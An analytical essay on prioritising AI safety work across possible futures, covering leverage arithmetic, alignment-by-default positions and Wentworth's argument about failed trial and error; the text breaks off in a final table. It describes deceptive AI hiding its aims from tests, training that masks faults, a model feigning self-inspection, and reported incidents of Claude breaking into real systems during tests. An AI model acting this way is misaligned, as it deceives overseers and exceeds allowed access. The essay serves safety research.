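# Three reasons an AI future gets discounted: default success, hopelessness and crowding

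## What it means to discount an AI future

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it goes into alignment research, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes as developing techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm. The paper adds that every such technique may well fail under some conditions. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case, the result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against the wishes of the people they should be serving.

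Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, how soon it will matter, or how much companies and governments will do about it, so people choosing what safety work to do consider several possible futures. They often discount some of these futures, which here means giving them less weight than their probability suggests because extra effort there seems to change little. This is unrelated to the economist's discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits because they arrive late.

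Three separate judgments can lead to such a discount:

- Default success is the judgment that a future goes well without additional effort, and it answers the question "Will this turn out well anyway?"
- Hopelessness is the judgment that no available action noticeably improves a future, and it answers the question "Can anything help?"
- Crowding is the judgment that others already do so much in a future that one more unit of effort adds little, and it answers the question "Who else is working on this?"

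A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

### One year of work, several futures

A researcher with one year to work and no settled view of what is coming might consider the scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which differ in how much political will exists to deal with misalignment. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little backing and limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimated risk of takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

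The researcher could prepare for a treaty, develop methods that the small team in Plan D would have the resources to use, or try to build political will where there is none. Knowing which future is most likely or most dangerous is not enough to decide between these. Greenblatt recommends aiming mainly at Plans C and D, which are neither the safest nor the most dangerous of the five.

The leverage in a future is how much one more unit of effort improves the outcome if that future turns out to be the real one. A future's priority is its probability multiplied by its leverage and by the value at stake. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much priority can differ from probability. It assumes that the value at stake is the same in all three futures, so only probability and leverage affect the comparison.

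| Future | Probability | Gain in the chance of success from one year's work, if this future is real (percentage points) | Probability × gain | Share of total priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary methods are enough | 60% | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 18% |
| Alignment is hard but solvable | 25% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 77% |
| Only a worldwide halt would help | 15% | 0.001 | 0.00015 | 5% |

The researcher still believes the first future is by far the most likely, but it gets 18% of the weight instead of 60%. This drop comes entirely from the estimated gains, which nobody can look up. If the true gain in the first future were ten times larger, that future would get about 69% of the weight and the advice would reverse. Default success, hopelessness and crowding are all arguments that the gain in a future is small.

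The figures in the column also apply to only one kind of work. They might suit someone who designs training methods, but a diplomat with arms control experience would have reason to enter a larger number in the bottom row.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders faced a similar difficulty when they compared causes such as malaria and criminal justice, and they settled on a three-part test. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how far extra resources would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how few resources it already has. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in an online effective altruism wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the grantmaker that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014.

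The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that form and calls the parts scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio, and the middle terms cancel when one multiplies them:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last ratio measures neglectedness. An extra million dollars is a 1% increase for a problem that receives $100 million a year and a 0.01% increase for one that receives $10 billion. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, this should matter because people take the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for later donors. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously,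 so it is less likely to be the next donor's top choice. The article adds that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

Crowding reduces neglectedness, and hopelessness reduces tractability. Default success affects importance, though less obviously, since a takeover would be just as bad in a future where it is unlikely. But a solution would do less good there. If the chance of takeover is 1%, even a perfect solution removes only that 1%. We can count this as low importance, or we can count the value at stake in full and treat the smaller benefit as low leverage, as in the definition of priority. Doing both would discount the future twice for the same fact.

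"Leverage" also has a narrower technical use. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which describes how work already done on a problem affects the value of further work. The table above uses the word in a broader sense that covers all three reasons.

Measuring neglectedness is harder than the formula suggests, because much useful effort comes from people with other goals. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few people work directly on preventing the causes and most progress is probably due to general biomedical research. The organisation therefore usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness, and expects indirect effort to show up as lower solvability. It has no general method for accounting for others' future effort, beyond advising people to consider where resources are heading. AI safety raises both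 difficulties, since companies test their products for commercial reasons and future spending could be very different from today's.

### Two meanings of "default"

Whether a future goes well by default depends on whose effort the speaker leaves out. "Default" can mean what happens if nobody makes any further effort, or what happens if everyone else does what they are expected to do and only the effort under consideration is missing.

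Whether an AI future succeeds by default can depend on what "default" means. Suppose companies are about to deploy AI systems that pass today's tests but would deceive their operators once they controlled important computers. If all safety work stopped now, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be 20%. But forty researchers at the companies and a government institute are building tests that expose the deception, and they have funding for three more years. With their work, the chance is 97%. This future is probably a failure if "default" means no further effort by anyone, and very probably a success if it means that the researchers carry on.

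Which figure to use depends on who is deciding. A forty-first researcher should start from 97%, because the other forty will be there either way, but a minister considering whether to close the institute can't, because that figure assumes the institute's work continues. If all forty researchers left because 97% seemed safe enough, the chance would fall to 20%.

Most writers who predict alignment by default assume considerable effort as part of the default. agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, bases the prediction on evidence from alignment research on today's language models. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects developers to test their systems and patch faults as they appear. Other arguments are closer to the no-effort meaning, because in them ordinary training produces most of the alignment. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth gave one such route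 about a 10% chance of working. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) attributes good behaviour mainly to the human text that developers first train a model on.

The baseline in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, also by Karnofsky, lies between the two. It assumes essentially no growth in the size or influence of the fields that focus on existential risk from misaligned AI, and no highly surprising insights from them. Karnofsky sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even so. But this baseline still includes the fields' existing work, so it is not evidence about what would happen if people stopped working on the problem.

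Default success and crowding overlap when the default includes other people's expected effort. The forty-first researcher might discount a future because it has a 97% chance of going well, and again because forty people are already working on the problem. But the chance is that high because of those forty people, so discounting for both reasons counts their effort twice.

### Five positions on how hard alignment is

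The essay *different senses of alignment by default* sorts futures into five positions by how much effort alignment takes, from most to least optimistic. It is unsigned and undated, and LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, automatically rejected it under a rule against text written or edited by language models. The essay therefore has no authority beyond its argument, which sets out two of the three reasons with unusual clarity.

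| Position | What prevents catastrophe | Policy that follows, according to the essay | The author's own credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it | Almost nothing for alignment; attend to misuse and economic disruption | No figure; finds the evidence weak |
| Semi-weak alignment by default | Market incentives to build safe and useful products | Light rules on transparency, or none | Low but not negligible |
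| Weak alignment by default | Market incentives plus normal concern among staff, existing norms and expected policy | Moderate rules that build on existing ones; protection for whistleblowers | Substantial |
| Tractable alignment | Targeted research, new but plausible policy, and elevated concern among staff | Large research funding, liability reform, active regulation of the most advanced AI | A bit below 50% |
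| Intractable alignment | Radical limits on AI development, probably through an international pause | Treaties and monitoring of computing power | Not negligible; similar to semi-weak |

The positions in the first three rows are all called "alignment by default", but each relies on more work by other people than the one before. Only the strong position could hold if nobody did anything further. The semi-weak position depends on companies responding to their customers, and the weak one depends on regulators and worried employees doing their usual jobs. Anyone who takes the term to mean no effort at all has therefore misunderstood the semi-weak and weak positions.

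The essay's main idea is affectable worlds, where human choices have the greatest marginal effect on the outcome. If the strong position is true, special effort on misalignment is wasted. Under the semi-weak and weak positions, it helps a little but isn't necessary. If alignment is intractable, the only useful interventions are restricting or stopping AI development, which would be immensely hard to coordinate and enforce. That leaves tractable alignment, where the author holds that special effort is both necessary and sufficient. The underlying idea is sound, since effort has the most room to change an outcome that is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, and the logistic formula makes this relation exact.

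The essay then offers a formula:

expected value of an intervention = probability of the world × value of the intervention in that world × tractability of the intervention

This formula has nearly the same form as the one for priority, but "value of the intervention" is ambiguous. If it already means what the intervention can be expected to achieve, multiplying by tractability counts the difficulty twice. The formula works if "value" means the good that success would do.

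The author concludes from this that tractable alignment can dominate the calculation even at a probability well below 50%. This is mathematically possible. If the stakes are equal, a future with probability p has more than half of the total priority when its leverage is more than (1 − p)/p times the probability-weighted average leverage of the other futures. That factor is about 1.2 at a probability of 45%, 3 at 25%, and 9 at 10%. The author's own estimate is just below 50%, so a slight advantage in leverage is enough. At 10%, the argument would need evidence of how large the advantage is, and the essay only ranks the futures by leverage.

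The discount on an AI future depends on the chances of good and bad outcomes within that future, which can't be determined from the overall odds for AI. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky expresses little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of takeover under 10% or over 90%. But odds of 50% could describe either one future whose outcome is open or an even split between a future that is sure to go well and one that is sure to go badly. In the second case, extra effort would change nothing in either future.

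An AI future that gets little weight for one problem may deserve more for another. The author grants that even under strong alignment by default, effort can still affect misuse and how people share the benefits of AI. A participant in the discussion of *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues for spreading bets across possible worlds and giving alignment by default a substantial probability, even if it is less than half. Policies can also have effects in futures their designers didn't have in mind. The essay's author worries that measures designed for intractable alignment could do harm if alignment is tractable, and an assessment of those measures should include that possible harm.

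The essay's argument rests almost entirely on default success and hopelessness. It only implies crowding, by remarking that additional interventions bring diminishing returns where markets, norms and ordinary policy already solve most of the problem. Its formula has no term for neglectedness. A second version of the text, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, favors work on tractable alignment because it is more tractable than work in the intractable case and more important than work in the default cases, and does not compare how many people already work on each. Yet both versions describe tractable alignment as the working hypothesis of most AI safety researchers and the apparent premise of most of Coefficient Giving's grants in the field. By that account, most of the field already works on the future that the essay ranks as the highest priority. How much this lowers leverage depends on the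 number of people and the amount of money relative to the problem, and the essay gives figures for neither.

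## The arithmetic behind the three reasons

### When a future drops out of a decision

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage named this reasoning the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) quotes his remark that no other principle of its kind "finds such ready acceptance".

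Savage also gave a formal version, known as P2, which *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (Liu, 2017) proves is strictly stronger than the informal one. According to P2, if two actions have the same consequences in some circumstances, the choice between them should depend only on the circumstances where their consequences differ. Suppose a charity can pay either for tests that detect deception in AI systems or for better computer security at AI companies. If everything the charity cares about turns out the same either way in some future, that future gives it no reason to prefer either grant, even if its probability is 90%. The charity can keep that estimate and still base its choice entirely on the remaining 10%.

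This condition is demanding because it covers every action under consideration and every outcome that matters. Suppose the charity could also campaign for a worldwide pause in AI development. In a future where nobody loses control of AI whatever the charity does, a successful campaign would still delay new medicines, which counts against it. The charity can ignore this future when it compares the tests with the security work, but not when it compares either with the campaign.

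Not everyone accepts P2. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023), which shares its title with Pearl's paper, reports a common view that P2 is the most contentious of the rationality requirements specific to uncertainty. Someone who especially values guarantees might reject it. If one future is certain to go well, a cautious grant that secures success in the other future guarantees success overall, and this person may prefer it to a gamble with a higher average payoff. If the first future is certain to go badly, no grant can guarantee success, and the same person may prefer the gamble. The calculations below use expected value, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, and anyone who chooses by expected value satisfies P2.

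The principle also fails when an action changes which future occurs. Pearl recounts an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances in a mayoral election. If the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, buying before the vote could be a terrible deal even if buying after it would be a good one whoever won.

An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose development is equally likely to be slow, with an 80% chance of success, or rushed, with a 10% chance, so the overall chance of success is 45%. A new technique improves the chances in both cases, to 85% and 15%. But it also makes AI cheaper to build, which raises the probability of a rush to 70% and lowers the overall chance of success to 36%.

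Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where the circumstances are independent of the action. Pearl considers this too strict and excludes only cases where the action causes the circumstances to change. For example, there might be more safety researchers in futures where AI arrives early, but the principle still applies despite this correlation as long as their choice of work doesn't make AI arrive early.

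### Why leverage is greatest at even odds

The sure-thing principle applies when the choice of action makes no difference at all in a future. Most discounts concern futures where it makes a small difference, and for these we need to know how small. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential answer in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Shlegeris suggests treating the chance of success as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between the progress people have made on alignment and the difficulty of the problem:

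chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The chance of success is 50% where progress equals difficulty. The curve is steepest there and almost flat at both ends. Where the chance of success is p, the curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A small step of progress therefore adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as at 1% or 99%. The slope is still at least half its maximum anywhere between about 15% and 85%.

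By this argument, people who think success is likely should focus on futures where alignment is harder than they expect, and people who think failure is likely should focus on futures where it is easier, because that is where each group will find the steep part of the curve. Shlegeris observes that many prominent alignment researchers put the risk well below 50%, and that they often work on surprisingly bad scenarios for this reason. They can agree that such a scenario is unlikely and still have a good reason to work on it.

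How far an optimist should shift towards less hopeful futures depends on probability as well as slope. Suppose a researcher's central estimate is a 90% chance of success, and she puts about two thirds of the probability on futures where the chance is between 67% and 98%. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, probability multiplied by slope is greatest in futures with about a 75% chance of success. Futures at 50% offer more leverage, but she considers them too unlikely to be her top priority. Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in reply to Shlegeris that other people's choices matter too, since everyone else might already be working on the futures at 50%.

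### From effort to the chance of success

Shlegeris's curve starts from progress, but donors and researchers decide how much effort to supply. A simple model connects effort to success through log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b ln(x)

Here x is the total effort in a future, including other people's. The number b measures how strongly effort affects the odds of success, and a covers everything else that affects them. If b is 1, doubling the effort doubles the odds. If b is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and if b is 0, extra effort doesn't change them.

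The gain from one more unit of effort follows in three steps:

1. When x is large, one more unit raises ln(x) by about 1/x, so it raises the log-odds by about b/x.
2. A small rise in log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that rise. This is the slope of the logistic curve.
3. Multiplying the two gives the leverage: b × p(1 − p) ÷ x.

With b = 1, even odds and 100 researcher-years of effort, one more year adds about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of success.

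Each of the three reasons makes this expression small. Default success means p is near 1, so 1 − p is near 0. Hopelessness can come from a p near 0 or a b near 0. Crowding means x is large.

The model uses the logarithm of effort because people rarely know how hard a research problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that is solved only when total effort reaches some threshold, with no benefit before then. Anyone who doesn't know even the threshold's order of magnitude should spread their belief over a wide range. Suppose it lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Every doubling of effort within that range then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each additional year adds a hundredth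 as much in the larger field.

The logistic model replaces this even spread with a bell-shaped one, in which b reflects how precisely people can estimate the threshold. A b of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 6 in either direction, and a b of 0.5 to a factor of about 38.

Leverage peaks at 50% only among futures that differ in difficulty but have received the same effort, so the best time to join a field is not necessarily when its chance of success reaches 50%. Suppose a future with b = 1 has a 50% chance of success after 100 researcher-years. After 10 years of effort, its chance is about 9%, and one more year adds roughly 0.8 percentage points. After 1,000 years, its chance is about 91%, and one more year adds roughly 0.008 points. Both chances are equally far from 50%, but leverage is a hundred times lower at the later point because the best opportunities have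 already been taken.

Other people's work therefore affects leverage by raising both p and x. The forty-first researcher can include both effects if p and x describe the same forty colleagues. Double counting occurs when someone estimates what one more researcher would add to the existing forty, then reduces that estimate again because the field is crowded.

### Low odds and ineffective actions

A low chance of success is weak evidence that a future is hopeless. Suppose the outcome depends on whether a foreign government has already stolen a powerful AI model, and nobody can find out or respond in time. The chance of success might be 50%, but b is zero and no available action helps, so this future is hopeless in the sense that matters for choosing work. Another future might have only a 2% chance of success but not be hopeless in that sense, because one overlooked measure could multiply the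 odds by twenty and raise the chance to 29%.

Forecasts of success are evidence about p, but judging b requires evidence about particular actions. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes when extra resources do unusually little. A problem may be impossible in principle, or nobody may have a plan of attack, and both may be true of teleportation. Returns may also be far from logarithmic.

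Kwa argues that extreme intractability is otherwise rare. As a baseline, Kwa takes a problem on which doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are at least that tractable. Anyone who sets b close to zero should therefore be able to give a specific reason.

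One such reason may be that hardly anyone is working on the problem. A commenter on Kwa's essay points out that severe neglect often means that no good plan exists, or that no organisation could use the money. A small x makes leverage look high, but if few people work on the problem because nothing works, b is small too.

Doubt about whether an action will work reduces its leverage but doesn't eliminate it. Leverage is proportional to b, so an action with a 10% chance of working has 10% of the leverage it would have if it were certain to work. A reply in the discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* applies the same rule to problems that may be impossible, by multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists.

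### Log-odds and percentage points

The same proportional improvement in the odds can raise the chance of success by many percentage points or almost none, depending on the starting odds. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a badly run company that builds trading drones. An investor hopes that advice could raise the company's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against success are more like 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. The expert adds that a project with a 15% chance would be on the useful part of the curve.

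The table applies the same fivefold improvement to other starting points. Log-odds rise by about 1.6 in every row.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 9.3% | 7.3 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 98% | 99.6% | 1.6 |

The table also shows that the leverage formula works only for small changes. Other things being equal, a researcher-year adds as much to the chance of success at 2% as at 98%. But a fivefold improvement in the odds adds more than four times as much at 2% as at 98%, because it moves the future towards the steep part of the curve. A government planning a huge programme, or a researcher hoping for a breakthrough, should compare the chances before and after instead of relying on the formula.

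Log-odds are useful for describing a contribution when people disagree about the chance of success. Two researchers might agree that a new method doubles the odds, even if one thinks this raises the chance from 50% to 67% and the other thinks from 1% to 2%. Yudkowsky later proposed gains in log-odds as a goal in their own right. But expected value depends on probability, so anyone dividing effort between futures needs to convert the gain into percentage points. For the drone company, a fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance of success by about four in a million.

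People disagree about where AI safety lies on the curve. Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that humanity isn't stuck at the bottom and that every improvement helps its odds.

### Four futures compared

The following figures are invented. Stakes and b are assumed to be the same in every future, and effort is in researcher-years. Priority is probability × p(1 − p) ÷ x, in units of b/100,000.

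| Future | Probability | Chance of success (p) | Effort (x) | Priority | Share of total priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45% | 0.98 | 100 | 8.8 | 16.9% |
| Hopeless | 15% | 0.02 | 100 | 2.9 | 5.6% |
| Crowded | 25% | 0.60 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 5.7% |
| Affectable | 15% | 0.50 | 100 | 37.5 | 71.8% |

The affectable future has a probability of 15% but gets about 72% of the weight. The easy future is three times as likely but gets about 17%. One more researcher-year adds the same amount in the easy and hopeless futures, so the easy future has higher priority than the hopeless one only because it is more likely.

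Of the three reasons, crowding makes the largest difference to a single row. If the crowded future had the same 60% chance of success but only 100 researcher-years of effort, its priority would be 60 instead of 3, the highest of the four. At 160 researcher-years, its priority would match that of the affectable future. Someone who discounts it for crowding therefore needs to know whether the 2,000 researcher-years are relevant to the problem in question.

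Small differences between high chances of success can also change the result. Lowering the easy future's chance from 98% to 90% raises its priority from 8.8 to 40.5, slightly above the affectable future's. In ordinary conversation, people might describe either chance as "probably fine", but the two chances lead to different advice.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula relies on diminishing returns, and some work doesn't have them. Kwa gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each extra dollar spent removes about as much as the last. Some safety work may be like this, such as checking a long list of systems one by one. In that case, earlier effort doesn't reduce the value of the next unit until the job is finished, so dividing by x exaggerates crowding.

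Other problems have increasing returns at first. A commenter on Kwa's essay gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could supply billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance. The leverage formula gets such cases badly wrong because it predicts enormous gains when x is close to zero. Early money can still help by attracting later money, but the commenter notes that far more than $2 million was obviously coming anyway.

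A known threshold changes the calculation. If a treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate and has 66, the next vote is worth far more than a smooth curve would predict. Cotton-Barratt mentions an intermediate case, in which part of a problem is of unknown difficulty and the rest is a predictable task that takes 1,000 units of effort. Nobody can solve the problem without completing that task, however lucky they are with the uncertain part.

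The figures in each row must also describe the same problem. *ITN 201* (2025) warns against using a broad version of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow one to estimate how much others invest. Here, that mistake would mean dividing the stakes of AI takeover as a whole by the handful of people working on one test for deception. Almost any specialised project would look neglected if measured this way.

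The ranking can also change if the stakes, meaning the difference in value between success and failure, vary across futures. They could be smaller where another disaster is likely to follow even if alignment succeeds. In the example, to match the affectable future's priority, the stakes would have to be about 4.3 times as high in the easy future, 12.5 times as high in the crowded future and 12.8 times as high in the hopeless future.

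The affectable future's 50% chance of success could be the average of two equally likely versions, one with a 98% chance and one with a 2% chance. If b and x stay the same, its priority falls from 37.5 to 2.9, and the easy future's priority becomes the highest of the four.

The four estimates of success may also share an error. If they all wrongly assume that tests will catch deceptive systems, the odds of success might be seven times worse in every future. The easy future's chance of success would fall from 98% to 87.5%, and the affectable future's from 50% to 12.5%. The easy future would then have about 73% of the priority and the affectable future about 24%, almost the reverse of the original result. If the researcher gives the error a 20% chance and averages the priorities, the easy future gets about 31% and the affectable future about 60%.

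Finally, the priorities leave out any effect on which future occurs. The overall chance of success is each future's probability multiplied by its chance of success, summed over all the futures, so an action can also help by making better futures more likely. With b = 1, a researcher-year that helps only in the affectable future adds about 0.04 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the hopeless future to the affectable one would add about 0.05 percentage points. This matters for Greenblatt's Plans A to E, which differ in political will. A campaign that builds political will might do little for a small team already working under Plan D but still be worthwhile because it makes Plans B and C more likely.

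## Futures expected to go well without extra help

### The argument from trial and error

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth starts from this habit and draws a conclusion about where AI safety work belongs. The argument has three steps:

1. If people can see what is wrong with AI systems and correct it by trial and error, they can probably fix it, and humanity probably survives.
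2. Disasters therefore happen mostly in futures where trial and error fails.
3. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore work mostly on those futures.

Anyone who accepts all three steps discounts the futures where trial and error works, however likely they are, because they go well by default.

Most of the essay describes how trial and error can fail. Two ways were already familiar in 2022. A sudden jump in capabilities might leave developers only one attempt at the system that follows it, and a deceptive system might behave well to hide its real aims. Wentworth thinks some simpler failures are more robust.

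Training can hide a problem without fixing it. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth sees the same mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the highly rated kinds become more common. Some faults disappear, but those that raters overlook survive, and the next fault is harder to find. This can happen even with a weak model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

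Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, receive a design that works perfectly and publish it without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a historical example. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test could not reveal the harm, which appeared only after decades of large-scale use.

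The last failure, which Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, involves goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether he got it right. Wentworth argues that alignment is mostly this second kind of problem, since working out what people want is central to it.

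### Testing the three steps

The first step is plausible, but even when people can see a problem, someone still has to fix it in time. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another that a British government institute reported, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, yet they still contributed to the break-ins. These incidents were far from catastrophic, so there was time to try again, but a company in a hurry could leave a more dangerous fault in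 place for just as long.

The second step depends on how common each kind of future is. Suppose trial and error works in 80% of futures, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95%, and fails in the other 20%, where the chance is 40%. The total risk is 16%, and three quarters of it comes from the futures where trial and error fails. Suppose instead that trial and error works in 90% of futures, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in those is only 90%. If the chance in the other futures is still 40%, the futures where trial and error works contribute 9 percentage points of risk and the others contribute 6. Most disasters would then happen in futures where trial and error works, even though each of those futures is much safer.

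The third step is the weakest. A commenter on the essay pointed out that futures where trial and error fails deserve attention only if people can make progress in them, and that technical progress usually comes from trial and error. The remaining methods may be poor, so b in the leverage formula could be low in exactly the futures that contain most of the risk. In the first example above, those futures contain three times as much risk as the others. If the fraction of risk that a year of work removes is less than a third as large in those futures as in the others, the year is better spent on the futures where trial and error works.

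The argument also treats the probabilities of the two kinds of future as fixed, although present work partly determines which kind occurs. Developers can build secure environments for testing dangerous systems and tools that reveal what a model is computing. They can also keep some tests out of training and halt a project if a model fails them, which guards against training that hides a problem without fixing it. In the first example, moving one percentage point of probability from futures where trial and error fails to those where it works reduces the total risk by 0.55 percentage points. To get the same reduction without changing those probabilities, researchers would have to raise the chance of success in the bad futures from 40% to 42.75%.

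Whether trial and error works depends partly on developers' choices, though a defender of the third step could reply that it depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. Developers may have no control over a sudden jump in capabilities, but they have much more control over whether they train against their own warning signs. Even if they get only one critical attempt with the most powerful systems and can't safely learn from failures there, they can get a great deal of practice beforehand by building weaker systems with deliberate faults, such as a model trained to deceive, and checking whether their methods detect the faults.

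These objections weaken Wentworth's advice but don't refute it. Futures where trial and error fails are still a good place to look for neglected risks, but much of the best work may be to make trial and error possible.

### How far trial and error could go

Max Harms has tested the argument on a hard case, training AI systems to be corrigible, which means that they help people correct them or shut them down. His proposal, CAST ("corrigibility as singular target"), is to train for corrigibility alone. Wentworth cited the 2022 essay as a reason to think that ordinary training methods can't produce such a system, and Harms replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Both expect an attempt to fail, but Wentworth is sure of it, while Harms doubts that anyone can know this in advance.

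Harms imagines Yunna, a system about as capable as a person that can run as thousands of cooperating copies. Its overseers control the number and speed of the copies and can read its reasoning. Specialists study its internal workings and set traps to catch misbehaviour. Its training examples show people's best guess at corrigible behaviour but contain mistakes, so Yunna behaves well in familiar situations but might behave very badly in others. Could careful people improve such a system step by step until it was fully corrigible?

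Harms groups Wentworth's obstacles into three and gives each a rough chance of causing disaster: 25% for a jump in capabilities, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms offers this as thinking aloud. The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent, but a careful project might be better than a careless one at avoiding all of them. With the same three figures, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the projects that avoid the most likely obstacle always avoid the other two. However, the scenario assumes an extremely cautious team led by a wise person, which few people would take for granted.

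In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth objects that training can reward Yunna for seeming to search its own mind for bad intentions, but can't directly reward it for actually searching, and pretending might be easier. Harms compares this with teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may be cheating, but harder questions, a test taken alone and an essay on the principles all add evidence of real understanding. Wentworth answers that people who replace something hard to measure with something easy to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the easy measurement.

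This disagreement affects how to recognise a future that will go well by default. If Harms is right, good behaviour under varied and difficult tests is a reason to expect success. If Wentworth is right, a future heading for disaster can produce the same test results as a safe one, so a researcher who relies on them will sometimes discount a dangerous future as safe.

### What produces success by default

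Of the causes behind the five positions on the difficulty of alignment, only the nature of AI would still have an effect if everyone stopped trying. Market incentives work through people. For example, a customer complains that a model deletes files, a product manager makes the complaint a priority, and engineers change the training. These incentives are weakest where customers can't tell good work from bad. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt expects companies to fix fairly quickly the faults that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the others.

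Staff, norms and policy are even more obviously the result of other people's effort. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is evidence against the view that AI automatically behaves better as it becomes more capable. It also supports the view that things can go well by default, if "default" includes companies that test their models and act on the results. The good outcome depended on people writing the standards, running the tests and being willing to accept the delay.

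An estimate of default success that relies on companies' safety decisions should change when those decisions do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows a dispute about Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that a new version of its safety policy had dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed actions that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons and support for a state safety law. Whoever is right, both were describing decisions made by a few people under commercial pressure.

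The estimate should also change if many people act on it. If success is likely because of the forty researchers building tests for deception, they could all leave because success seems likely, and it would then become less likely. This can't happen if success is likely because of the nature of AI, so an optimist's reason for expecting success matters a great deal.

### Rounding a small risk to zero

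In the earlier comparison of four futures, lowering the easy future's chance of success from 98% to 90% raised its priority above that of the affectable future. The table adds other values for that chance and keeps everything else the same, so the affectable future's priority stays at 37.5.

| Chance of success in the easy future | Its priority | Its share of total priority |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0.9 | 2% |
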